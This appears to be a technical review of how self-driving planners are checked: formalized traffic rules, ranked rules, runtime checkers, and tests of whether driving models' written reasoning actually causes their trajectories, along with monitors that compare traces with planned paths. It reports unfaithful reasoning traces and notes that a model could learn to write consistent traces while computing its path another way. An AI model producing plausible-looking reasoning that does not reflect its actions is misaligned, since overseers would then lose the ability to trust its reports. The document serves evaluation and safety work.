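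Some legal terms must be defined before they can be written as a formula. Rule 171 of the UK's Highway Code tells drivers at a stop sign to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates the rule into logic, warns that people know how to handle such nuanced terms but autonomous systems may not. RSS could supply a definition, since it calculates what gap is safe under stated assumptions.

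Translating a whole traffic code by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had several language models independently translate each section of Virginia's driving law into formulas. Their program converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of every sequence of events the formula allows, and finds sequences that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models then check those sequences against the legal text and revise the formulas until they agree or the program reaches a limit.

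The researchers reviewed 106 sections, and the formulas for 89 of them (84%) met a necessary condition for being correct, though some of those may still be wrong. The law is also hard to interpret. In first drafts, four models produced formulas with the same meaning for only 25% of the Virginia sections, compared with 87% of the short instructions in an older benchmark. The Virginia sections average 273 words and include exceptions and cross-references, while the older instructions average nine words. Somebody who knows the law would still have to check each formula before a car relied on it.

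Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, raised a highway planner's rate of compliance with formalized traffic laws from 14% to 84% using a system that detects and corrects potential violations. This rate measures whether the car obeyed the rules as written, not whether the engineers had translated the law correctly.

### When rules conflict

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every rule. A broken-down car may block a lane with a solid line beside it, so the vehicle behind must either cross the line or stop making progress. Writing an exception for every such case quickly becomes unmanageable because there are so many combinations.

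The alternative is to rank the rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic that measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. If the rule is to keep 1 meter from the broken-down car, a trajectory that leaves 0.7 meters falls short by 0.3 meters. The planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. In the paper's example, the best trajectory crosses the line, passes the car and returns to its lane. Another trajectory makes more progress but ranks lower because it doesn't return.

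To compare trajectories quickly, the method converts each rule violation to a whole number and combines these numbers into one score. Suppose there are three rules with violation levels from 0 to 15, ordered from most to least important as "no collision", "return to the lane" and "make progress". A trajectory with levels 0, 0 and 6 scores 0 × 256 + 0 × 16 + 6 = 6, and one with levels 0, 3 and 0 scores 48. The lower score is better, so no amount of progress can make up for failing to return to the lane. With ordinary weights, enough progress could outweigh a more important rule.

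With a strict ranking, engineers must decide in advance which rule matters more in every situation. Waymo's software ranked making way for other vehicles above waiting for a school bus, at least in some situations. Reviewers might have noticed this ordering in a written list, but a checker using the same ranking would have accepted a plan that followed it. Some researchers leave certain pairs of rules unranked, but then the system may be unable to compare two trajectories and need another way to choose between them.

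### Checking whether the trip can still succeed

A trajectory can also avoid every collision and still take the car somewhere it shouldn't go. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests for this by giving the checker a description of the trip: required checkpoints, a destination, restricted areas and a remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, such as a lane change, the checker predicts the next few steps and accepts the command only if the car would stay safe and could still complete the trip. Otherwise, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

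The predictive checker was tested in a simple highway simulator with faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or wasted the budget. Each method drove 108 simulated trips. Without a checker, 44% of trips succeeded. A Simplex checker that considered only driving safety detected none of the trip-level faults, and its success rate was also 44%. A checker that considered only the current state of the trip detected faults in 41% of trips, but its success rate was still 44% because it often reacted too late. The predictive checker raised the success rate to 73% and cut the rate of entering restricted areas from 31% to 15%.

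Success rose from 52% when the checker predicted one step ahead to 72% with four steps, but only to 73% with eight. On trips without inserted faults, the checker wrongly rejected 1% of good commands at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This irregular pattern is probably due to a small sample, since the reported success rates are all consistent with as few as six trips per setting.

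The fallback was the main weakness. In all 30 failed trips that Tsai and Hariri analyzed, it took over but couldn't rescue the trip, and 24 of those trips included a driving-safety failure. The system therefore doesn't meet the Simplex condition that the fallback keep the car safe. The test also favored the checker, because the inserted faults were the kinds it was built to detect. A restricted-area check would have stopped the Waymos that missed the closure signs in Phoenix only if the checker had received the closures from another source.

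### Holding back a maneuver

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, check whether the ego vehicle's maneuver fits what is happening between it and another vehicle. A small language model receives a text description of the other vehicle's position, speed and lane, and labels its intent as yielding, blocking, merging, passing or uncertain. A fixed table then gives a disagreement score *d* between that label and the ego vehicle's planned motion. With *c* as the model's confidence in the label, the divergence is

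*s* = (1 − *c*) + *d*.

Every tenth of a second, the system updates a running score by adding 30% of the new value to 70% of the old score. If the score reaches a threshold, the gate blocks sideways corrections and moves the planned trajectory back toward the center of the lane.

The main test replays a video of a real crash on a rural road. A pickup passed in the other direction, and the car then swerved across the centerline, left the road and rolled over. Xu and Sankar had no access to the car's planner, so they built a substitute that reproduced the swerve. The language model labeled the pickup as passing, with a confidence of 0.51, but the planned path crossed the lane line, so the disagreement was 0.8. That gives *s* = 0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29. This value alone would raise a running score of zero to 0.39, above the threshold of 0.35.

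The gate acted 234 milliseconds after the pickup had passed, which was 68 milliseconds after the drift began and 166 milliseconds before the car would have left its corridor. The car stayed in the corridor in all ten replays, but the decisions were identical each time, so the replays amount to one test. A simple check of whether the planned path left the corridor raised an alarm sooner, after 100 milliseconds. In the experiment, that check could only raise an alarm, so the result doesn't show that gating works better than a corridor check that can change the plan. In four other crash clips, the gate couldn't keep the car in its corridor because the car was already at the edge when the gate acted.

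The first version of the gate raised 1.54 false alarms per minute in ordinary city driving, all because it treated "uncertain" as half a disagreement. Once the researchers stopped counting uncertainty this way, the rate fell to 0.34 per minute. That is still about 20 an hour, but the estimate is based on two alarms in under six minutes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one every 24 minutes to more than one a minute. The rate on highway recordings was 7.5 per minute, largely because the lane detector looked for a yellow centerline that those roads didn't have.

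The language model's contribution seems small. On the five crash clips, the full score usually reacted fastest. But on a much larger set of recorded interactions, a rule that only checked for motion across a lane detected 80% of conflicts, while the full score detected 23% at the same false-alarm rate. Xu and Sankar caution that this test favors both methods, because the labeling rule that defined a conflict also produced the model's training labels and, like the simpler rule, uses sideways motion.

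### False alarms and excessive caution

A checker needs a very low rate of false alarms because it makes so many decisions. At ten trajectories a second, it checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejected one in 100,000, it would interrupt a good plan 18 times in 50 hours. If the car was about to pass a stopped school bus once in that time, the checker would make one useful intervention and 18 false ones. Each false one might brake the car in front of traffic. Reacting later to limit false alarms is also risky, as Uber's one-second braking delay was.

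In simulator tests for *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made a learned driving model miss a stationary obstacle, then added a checker with its own lidar-based detector. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the model crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. With the obstacle beside the lane, where it posed no danger, the model finished every run without the checker but only one in ten with it, because the checker was too cautious and kept stopping the car.

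Letting the checker use the model's lane detection, so that it only eased off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane, raised this to seven in ten. Another improvement is to tell the planner which limit it broke and let it try again before the fallback brakes the car. In a separate test with a planner that could use this information, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with the obstacle in its lane. Retrying is safe only if every accepted plan is safe, since a statistical test would let more bad plans through with each try.

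### Errors shared with the planner

A checker adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a planner misses one active school bus in 10,000, and a checker with its own sensing misses one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both miss the same bus once in 10 million encounters. If the checker instead uses the planner's detector, it misses every bus the planner misses, and the rate stays at one in 10,000.

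Bansal and colleagues prove a version of this. If the checker takes information from a component that also feeds the planner's obstacle detector, a fault in that component can affect both, and the guarantee no longer holds. They allow the checker to use lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But their definition of independence permits the two to share a source, such as the same camera images. If that source corrupts both, the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

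Their checker can be simple because it only checks whether something is there. A formula gives the height an object must have for its lidar method to be guaranteed to detect it at a given distance, and engineers can derive a safe maximum speed from that formula. But lidar measures shape and distance, so it can't detect whether a bus's red lights are flashing. A checker for the school-bus rule would probably need a camera and a learned detector, which engineers can't verify in the same way. They could prove that the checker applies the rule's formula correctly and still not know how often *B* is false when a bus is loading children.

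Giving the checker a different camera, network and training data would make it more independent of the planner, but both can still miss the same unusual bus. A monitor that reads the planner's reasoning trace is even less independent, because the planner's own model writes the trace. Developers therefore need to measure how often the checker misses a bus that the planner has missed. Those cases are rare, so a test fleet would take a long time to collect enough of them.

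## Testing whether a model's stated reasoning causes its driving

An engineer who can't identify a maneuver from the planned path may turn to the reasoning trace. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes Alpamayo's explanations as a way to "enable transparency and safety auditing". But a trace can be true and sensible without affecting the path. Suppose a model writes that it will stop for a school bus, and its planned path includes the stop. If the brake lights of the car in front actually caused the stop, the model may drive past the next bus it meets on an empty road.

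### Why agreement between text and path isn't enough

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, a model might drive better after writing a trace only because the extra tokens give it more computation, whatever the words are.

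Text and path can also agree because both depend on the same images, as they do in Alpamayo. Suppose a car blocks the lane in 50 of 100 recorded scenes, and the model writes "stop" and plans a stop in those 50 but does neither in the rest. Text and path would agree in all 100 scenes whether the planner followed the text or ignored it and relied on the images, so collecting more scenes of this kind wouldn't show which it did. Testers have to make the text and the images disagree, then check which one the path follows.

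Foutter and colleagues build this idea into a strict definition of faithfulness. For a trace with a single step, it comes to

*p*(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *o*) = *p*(*a* | *z*′),

where *o* is the model's input, *z* is the trace and *a* is the trajectory. The "do" means that a tester overwrites the trace with *z*′ instead of letting the model write it. The input *o* is missing from the right-hand side, so the images may affect the path only through the words. If the tester changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the path has to turn right even if the images suggest going straight.

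A one-sentence trace could hardly meet this standard in practice, because it doesn't give the position of the curb. For assessment, it is more useful to require only that the path change in the corresponding way when a tester changes the stated decision.

Under the strict definition, a faithful trace is always consistent with the path, so low consistency is evidence against faithfulness. High consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, because the trace may be a rationalization of a path that the model computed some other way.

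*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) provides evidence of the first kind from 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 across 100 recorded scenarios. The traces matched the scene only 42.5% of the time and missed 94 pedestrians. Consistency between reasoning and action averaged 48.3%. An assessor could reasonably refuse to accept R1's traces as a record of what the model detected or did. But these figures don't show whether the text influences the path, because a trace that omits a pedestrian could still be the reason the car fails to slow down.

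Foutter and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each reasoning trace fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the trace stayed much the same or got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning. The comparison can't show whether the traces influenced the paths, because the researchers didn't change any traces to see whether the path would change.

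### Replacing the text

To test whether the reasoning trace affects the planned path, a tester first lets the model write its trace and plan a path. The tester then replaces the trace and runs the planner again with the same images, recent vehicle motion and random starting noise. Any change in the path must come from the new text or from the procedure for inserting it.

Even a harmless rewording can move the path a little. Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

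Δ = *D*(*a*ₑ, *a*₀) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*₀).

Here *a*₀ is the path the model plans with its own trace, *a*ₑ the path with the edited trace and *a*ₚ the path with a paraphrase. *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths. An invented example with three points, each giving the distance traveled, shows the calculation:

| Text | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average distance from the original path |
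|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace: "Keep speed since the lane is clear" | 10.0 m | 20.0 m | 30.0 m | 0 |
| Paraphrase: "The lane is free, so maintain speed" | 10.1 m | 20.2 m | 30.3 m | 0.2 m |
| Edit: "Slow down for the stopped car" | 9.4 m | 18.2 m | 26.4 m | 2.0 m |

Changing the meaning moves the path by 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 meters. Manalu and colleagues divide this by the distance the path moves when they blank the cameras. If blanking moved it by 9 meters, changing the meaning would have 20% of that effect.

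*D* has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the car sped up or slowed down. If the edited text had made the car speed up and cover 10.6, 21.8 and 33.6 meters, the result would also have been 1.8 meters. A positive Δ is therefore evidence that the meaning of the text affects the driving, but not that the car did what the text described.

Testers also need to rule out side effects of the insertion procedure. Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber's AV Labs, checked for them by inserting each model's own unedited trace the same way they inserted the edited traces. Alpamayo's path did not change, and the path of ORION, another driving VLA, moved by less than 2 millimeters. A procedure that never delivered the text to the planner would also pass this check, so testers should confirm that the edited text changed what the planner received before they accept a finding of "no effect".

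### Words that slow the car whatever they mean

Nguyen and colleagues published their benchmark, VLADriveBench, in June 2026. They first measured agreement between each trace and the matching action by checking whether both could count as accelerating, both as holding speed, or both as slowing. ORION did best, with 74% to 100% agreement depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car in its lane. It tended to slow to a crawl early, and its traces still included instructions to slow down after it had almost stopped.

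Replacing the text reversed the ranking. The researchers took one trace from when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty simulated street. The planned path became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 meters at the three-second mark. When they shuffled the words at random, destroying the meaning, the path still became shorter in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 meters. Repeating the word "depicts" to the same length had nearly twice the effect.

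The trace that made ORION brake had recommended keeping speed. Traces about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light raised the car's average speed from 6.45 meters per second with ORION's own text to more than 8.1. ORION learned to drive in CARLA, the simulator used for these tests, so unfamiliar images don't explain the result.

The KAIST experiments support this finding with real images. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote ORION's text to give the opposite decision, its path changed no more than when they paraphrased the text. An assessor can conclude that the text affects ORION's driving, but that its meaning has little effect. The text therefore can't be used to explain ORION's actions, even though it agrees with them most of the time.

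### Alpamayo's response to false sentences

In the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted sentences. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about stopping for a stationary car while the model drove along an empty street. In a single plan, the sentence shortened the distance covered in two seconds by 0.39 meters. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 meters, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 meters.

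A shortfall of 0.39 meters in two seconds equals slowing at about 0.2 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. But the effect built up when the researchers let the car drive and kept inserting the sentence, because each new plan started from the speed and position the earlier plans had produced. With the sentence about the stationary car, the vehicle was 2.1 meters behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds.

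On a second simulated road, the model repeatedly got stuck because its traces described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It finished none of its four attempts. It finished every time when its trace was replaced with the sentence about accelerating. This is useful evidence because the model made the original errors itself.

The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the false sentence that the road was clear. Without that sentence, the car always stopped.

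| Obstacle | Crashes with the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how visually prominent each obstacle was. The first two results show that a wrong trace can lead this model to hit someone it would otherwise have stopped for. The third result is weaker evidence that a large obstacle overrides the text, because four runs without a crash are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate as high as 53%.

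These tests also reveal a trade-off. The more the trace influences the path, the more engineers can learn from it about why the car acted, but the more easily a mistake in the trace can become a mistake in the driving. Lack of influence is therefore not always a defect. An engineer may well want a car to keep driving when its text falsely mentions a red light and its cameras show a green one.

CARLA's simulated images probably exaggerate the text's influence on Alpamayo, which learned from recordings of real roads and may rely more on the text when it has trouble interpreting the images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes they measured as upper bounds, but they expect the direction of the effects to be the same on real roads.

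They also tested Alpamayo R1, and the sentence about the stationary car moved its path by only 0.07 meters. They credit reinforcement learning for the stronger effect in version 1.5, though it wasn't the only change between the versions.

### The same test on recorded roads

In an October 2026 study, Manalu and colleagues ran Alpamayo on real camera images from 349 recorded driving events. They changed the stated decision in three ways. They had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or swapped in a decision from another scene. They also deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The table shows how far the path moved on average, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

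| Change to the trace | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Swap in another scene's decision | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Replace with filler | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Delete | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Blank the cameras instead (no subtraction) | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

All three changes of meaning affected version 1.5, and the largest effect was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. R1 responded strongly to only one of the three. Manalu and colleagues describe the overall connection between reasoning and action as weak.

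Removing version 1.5's trace moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but contradicting the trace moved the path by about half a meter or more. One possible explanation is that the model's own trace usually repeats what the action expert can already get from the images. The trace would then add little in ordinary driving, but a wrong trace could still change the path. An assessor can conclude that the meaning of the trace has some effect on real roads, but not that the trace usually determines the maneuver.

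*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, calling the written reasoning "functionally decorative" with respect to action. The researchers took a recorded scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and inserted five conflicting explanations: being cautious about a pedestrian, braking for a red light, accelerating, turning left and turning right. Alpamayo 1.5's planned path hardly changed, even when they hid the images, the vehicle's past motion, or both.

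That last result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. With both the images and the motion history hidden, the text should have had more influence than usual, but it had none. The new text may never have reached the action expert, for example because the software reused a cache computed from the old trace. Chembu and colleagues don't describe a check that would rule this out. The same experiment did work on another model, OpenREAD, whose paths spread apart once the images were hidden, but that doesn't confirm that the insertion worked on Alpamayo.

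Even if the insertion worked, a single scene can't support a general claim about driving models. The paper's body limits the finding to four models "on this scene", but its appendix extends it to current driving VLAs in general. An assessor can use the experiment as an example of a path that didn't respond to text, but not as an estimate of how often that happens.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

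Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the planned paths. They selected scenes in which the trace announced a movement to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5 matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and R1 in 59 of 121 (49%), about what chance would produce. AutoVLA, a model from another team, matched in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) from the same dataset.

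But the side on which a path ends depends on the road as well as the maneuver. Over a distance *s*, a road with a constant curve of radius *R* moves sideways by about

*s*²/(2*R*).

At 10 meters per second, a 6.4-second path is 64 meters long. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of 2 kilometers, which a driver would barely notice, takes the road 64²/4,000 = 1.02 meters sideways. If the road curves to the right and the car nudges 1 meter to the left, the path ends almost exactly where it would have ended on a straight road with no nudge. With a radius of 500 meters, the road moves 4.1 meters sideways, and a path with the same leftward nudge ends about 3 meters to the right of that point.

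The test can also fail on a straight road when the car makes an out-of-lane nudge, for example to pass a parked van. If the car returns within the 6.4 seconds, its path ends near the center of the original lane, and tiny variations determine whether the path counts as left or right.

Manalu and colleagues don't describe correcting for the shape of the road or for the return to the lane. If most of the stated movements were small nudges unrelated to the bends in the road, a model that always carried out its stated maneuver could score close to 50%. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" in version 1.5 were only 0.01 meters apart, which is as consistent with this explanation as with a model whose text has no effect on its driving. The problem shouldn't affect turns at intersections, but the published totals don't separate turns from nudges.

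AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its text causes its driving either. Its left and right endpoints were about 7 meters apart on another dataset, so its stated movements there were probably larger and easier to classify. It also receives driving instructions, which could influence both its text and its path. Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text moved its path at most about 10% as much as blanking the cameras did. As with ORION, the text may therefore agree closely with the path without influencing it much.

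The left–right result shows that an assessor can't predict from Alpamayo's stated direction which side of its starting line the car will end up on. To establish that the car carried out the wrong maneuver in 84 scenes, which this result doesn't do, testers would have to measure movement relative to the lane over the whole path. A runtime monitor of consistency should measure this too.

### Changing the scene instead

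Testers can also change the camera images instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues identified the object cited in each trace as a reason for the decision, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to remove it from every camera view. They discarded any edit that left the object or a visible sign of it, such as the red glow of its taillights. This gave 157 object removals for Alpamayo 1.5. The model then generated a new trace and a new path.

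None of the new traces treated the missing object as present. This is good evidence that the traces respond to the objects they mention, but not that the path follows the trace, because the action expert also receives the edited images.

In one example, version 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, the trace instead described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. This comparison is more convincing than the left–right totals because both paths follow the same road, so the road's curvature can't explain the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues found other mismatches in their inspection but don't report how common they were.

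Foutter and colleagues added hazards instead of removing them, using an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. Another AI model, Gemini, judged whether each reasoning trace and each path responded appropriately. Alpamayo 1.5's trace did so in 16.9% of scenes and its path in 15.4%. Both did so, with the path matching the stated reason, in only 4.6%, or three scenes. If the trace and path responses were independent, both would be appropriate in about 1.7 scenes on average, so three isn't much evidence of a connection.

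In one scene with an inserted cyclist, Alpamayo's reasoning trace included a plan to yield, but its path involved steering without slowing down. The model had never trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores. Foutter and colleagues treat the test as a rough signal of robustness, not a measure of driving ability.

Foutter and colleagues also tried to train a model to reason more faithfully. A separate model, Pinocchio, scored each link in the sequence from scene to description, justification, decision, and path. When these scores were used as a reward, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% when the reward was for accurate paths alone, but the average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 meters. On the inserted hazards, the new model gave a matching response in five scenes, compared with Alpamayo's three. Foutter and colleagues report this as a 1.6-fold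 improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. They acknowledge that a model could learn to write consistent traces while still computing its path in some other way.

Chembu and colleagues described a change to the scene in words, such as a light being red instead of green, and asked models to plan a path for the changed scene. They then compared each plan with a reference path for that situation. Alpamayo 1.5's plan was essentially unchanged in 34% of 1,000 cases and adapted well in 17%. But the images still showed the original scene, so a model that planned from them did not follow the description, but it did not necessarily misjudge the road.

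Across the 13 models compared, accuracy on questions about cause and effect had almost no correlation with path error (*r* = −0.1). An assessor therefore shouldn't accept a good score on written questions about driving as evidence of good driving, or the reverse.

### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Nguyen and colleagues call the text's influence strong, Manalu and colleagues call it weak, and Chembu and colleagues found none. The three teams ran different tests on the same model:

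| | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Empty simulated roads, plus three obstacle tests | 349 recorded events | One recorded scene |
| Decisions inserted | Speed | Speed, direction or both | Speed and direction |
| Measure | Change in forward distance | Average movement in any direction, minus a paraphrase | Comparison of plotted paths |
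| Yardstick | The same drive with the model's own text | Effect of blanking the cameras | Whether five paths spread apart |

The first two results are closer than the words "strong" and "weak" suggest. In the simulator, the sentence about a stationary car affected one plan as much as slowing at about 0.2 m/s², which would end the plan about 4 meters short if it lasted the full 6.4 seconds. On recorded roads, the strongest edit moved the end of the path by 2.1 meters. These figures suggest a difference of around a factor of two for a single plan, though they aren't strictly comparable because the KAIST edits also changed direction and the simulator result is an extrapolation. The much larger figure of 20.1 meters came from inserting the same sentence repeatedly while the car drove, which is impossible with a fixed recording.

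The text is also most likely to affect the driving on an empty road, where the images neither call for braking nor rule it out. In recorded scenes, lane markings, other vehicles and traffic lights all constrain the path, so an edited sentence is only one of several influences. The simulated obstacle tests fit this explanation, since the false sentence had less effect as the obstacle became more prominent.

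The 19% figure isn't necessarily small, because blanking the cameras removes the lanes, traffic and lights all at once, while a sentence changes one decision. It would be surprising if the two had similar effects. An average can also hide what matters for safety. A mean effect of 0.64 meters could come from moving every path by that much, or from moving one path in five by 3.2 meters and leaving the rest unchanged. The second pattern would worry an assessor far more if the affected fifth included the scenes with pedestrians.

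The evidence that the trace influences speed is better than the evidence that it influences direction. Nguyen and colleagues tested only sentences about speed and recorded whether the car slowed down or sped up. Manalu and colleagues changed both speed and direction decisions but combined them in one unsigned distance, and road curvature is a problem for their separate test of direction. The trace may influence when Alpamayo brakes more than where it steers, but no published comparison has isolated the two.

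To test the school-bus decision, an assessor would need scenes with stopped buses and the exact model that will run in the car, which may be a smaller model distilled from Alpamayo. The assessor could replace the trace with "Proceed since the bus has retracted its stop arm" at every step while the arm is still out. If the car sets off, the trace influences that decision, and engineers have good reason to read it and to worry about its errors. If the car stays put in 300 independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the false sentence would make it set off less than 1% of the time. That would be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not show whether the original trace gave the real reason for waiting.

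## Monitoring whether the vehicle does what its reasoning says

An engineer can compare a reasoning trace with a planned trajectory without knowing whether one caused the other. If the trace states that the car will wait for a school bus but the trajectory has it moving off, at least one of them is wrong. Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, propose making this comparison while the vehicle drives. The trace would serve as a specification for the trajectory, and a runtime monitor would raise an alarm if the trajectory violated it.

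Engineers normally write a specification and review it before anyone relies on it. Here the specification is the reasoning trace, which the driving model writes anew for every plan, and some traces will be wrong. Someone or something therefore has to check that the trace is a sound description of what the car should do before a monitor checks whether the trajectory follows it.

### Screening the traces

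Yu and colleagues call a trace reliable if the images support every claim used to justify the maneuver, the maneuver is safe in the actual scene, and the claims together give a sensible reason for the maneuver. For example, a slower vehicle ahead and a safe gap in the next lane can justify a lane change.

To find out how often traces meet these criteria, the researchers built DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator with scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators judged each trace from the video without looking at the trajectory, so a good trajectory couldn't make a poor trace look better.

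Only 100 of the 150 traces were reliable. Of the other 50, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support, seven proposed an unsafe maneuver and six were incoherent (six traces failed two criteria). The results varied a lot between decisions:

| Stated decision | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
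| Change lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Traces were most reliable in routine driving and least reliable for maneuvers that depend on judging lanes and gaps, although some of these counts are very small. This pattern is unhelpful for a monitor because an independent check would be most useful in those maneuvers.

The labels are uncertain too. One annotator labeled most of the traces. A second independently labeled ten and agreed on nine. On a later set of more hazardous scenes, the second annotator agreed with only 13 of 19 reliability labels.

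### A left nudge that ends on the right

The researchers then tested monitors on the 100 reliable traces. For 26 of these traces, annotators had judged the vehicle's trajectory inconsistent, meaning that it contradicted, omitted or substantially departed from the stated maneuver.

The simplest monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to convert the trace into labels such as "steer left" or "stop", and derives labels of the same kind from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every maneuver in the trace appears in the trajectory, in the same order.

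Another monitor gives the trace and a list of waypoints, one every 0.8 seconds, to a judge, which is usually a large language model. The judge scores their consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. A judge can handle wording that isn't in any dictionary, but it has to work out from coordinates alone whether the car is changing lanes or following a bend.

The lane-aware monitor gives the judge that missing information. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map, picks the one that best fits the trajectory, and reports the car's distance from the center of that lane at each waypoint.

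One of the benchmark's traces shows why this matters: "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The car moves 1.50 meters left within its lane, from 0.96 meters right of the center to 0.54 meters left of it. But the lane bends right, shifting about 8.08 meters over the same stretch, so the trajectory ends 8.08 − 1.50 = 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial line of travel. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor that used raw waypoints flagged this plan as inconsistent, and the lane-aware monitor correctly accepted it.

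Yu and colleagues summarize each monitor's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of inconsistent plans that trigger an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best monitor flagged 21 of the 26 inconsistent plans and 4 of the 74 consistent ones. Its precision was 0.84 (21/25), its recall 0.81 (21/26), and its F1 score 0.82. The table gives the results and median time to reach a verdict for all four judges.

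| Judge | F1, raw waypoints | F1, lane-aware | Time, lane-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with it than Opus 5.5 did without it. Label matching had an F1 score of 0.38, slightly worse than the 0.41 that an alarm would have scored by going off for every plan (precision 0.26, recall 1).

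Some of the remaining errors came from reading the trace too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary car was creeping at a few centimeters per second. Others came from missing information about other road users. A judge that receives only the ego vehicle's motion can't determine whether the car is keeping its distance from the one in front, so mild acceleration sometimes caused a false alarm. A monitor for "yield to the cyclist" would have the same problem.

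### Keeping up with the planner

The model makes a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds for each. Label matching takes 2 milliseconds. Jev 1.14, which outputs a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, takes a median of 102 milliseconds, but it has the lowest F1 score of the four lane-aware judges. These times don't include preparing the lane information.

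DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could check about one plan in 38. A car moving at 10 meters per second would travel 37.5 meters before receiving its verdict. Qwen3.5-4B would finish checking a 6.4-second trajectory 24 seconds after the trajectory had ended. These delays come mostly from the hidden reasoning that the judges generate before their verdicts. Faster judges therefore seem possible, but none of those tested was both fast and accurate.

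A monitor may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap and a bad one may be replaced before the car has driven much of it. The monitor could also wait for two alarms in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B on 92 of the plans, waiting raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

### Inconsistent plans and unsafe plans

An inconsistent plan isn't necessarily dangerous. The trace might call for a lane change while the car harmlessly stays where it is. Annotators therefore also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car drove it:

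| | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Consistent | 2 | 72 | 3% |

With so few unsafe plans, the 95% confidence intervals for the two shares are wide, at about 12% to 48% and 0.3% to 9%. They don't overlap, so inconsistency is probably a real sign of danger in this benchmark.

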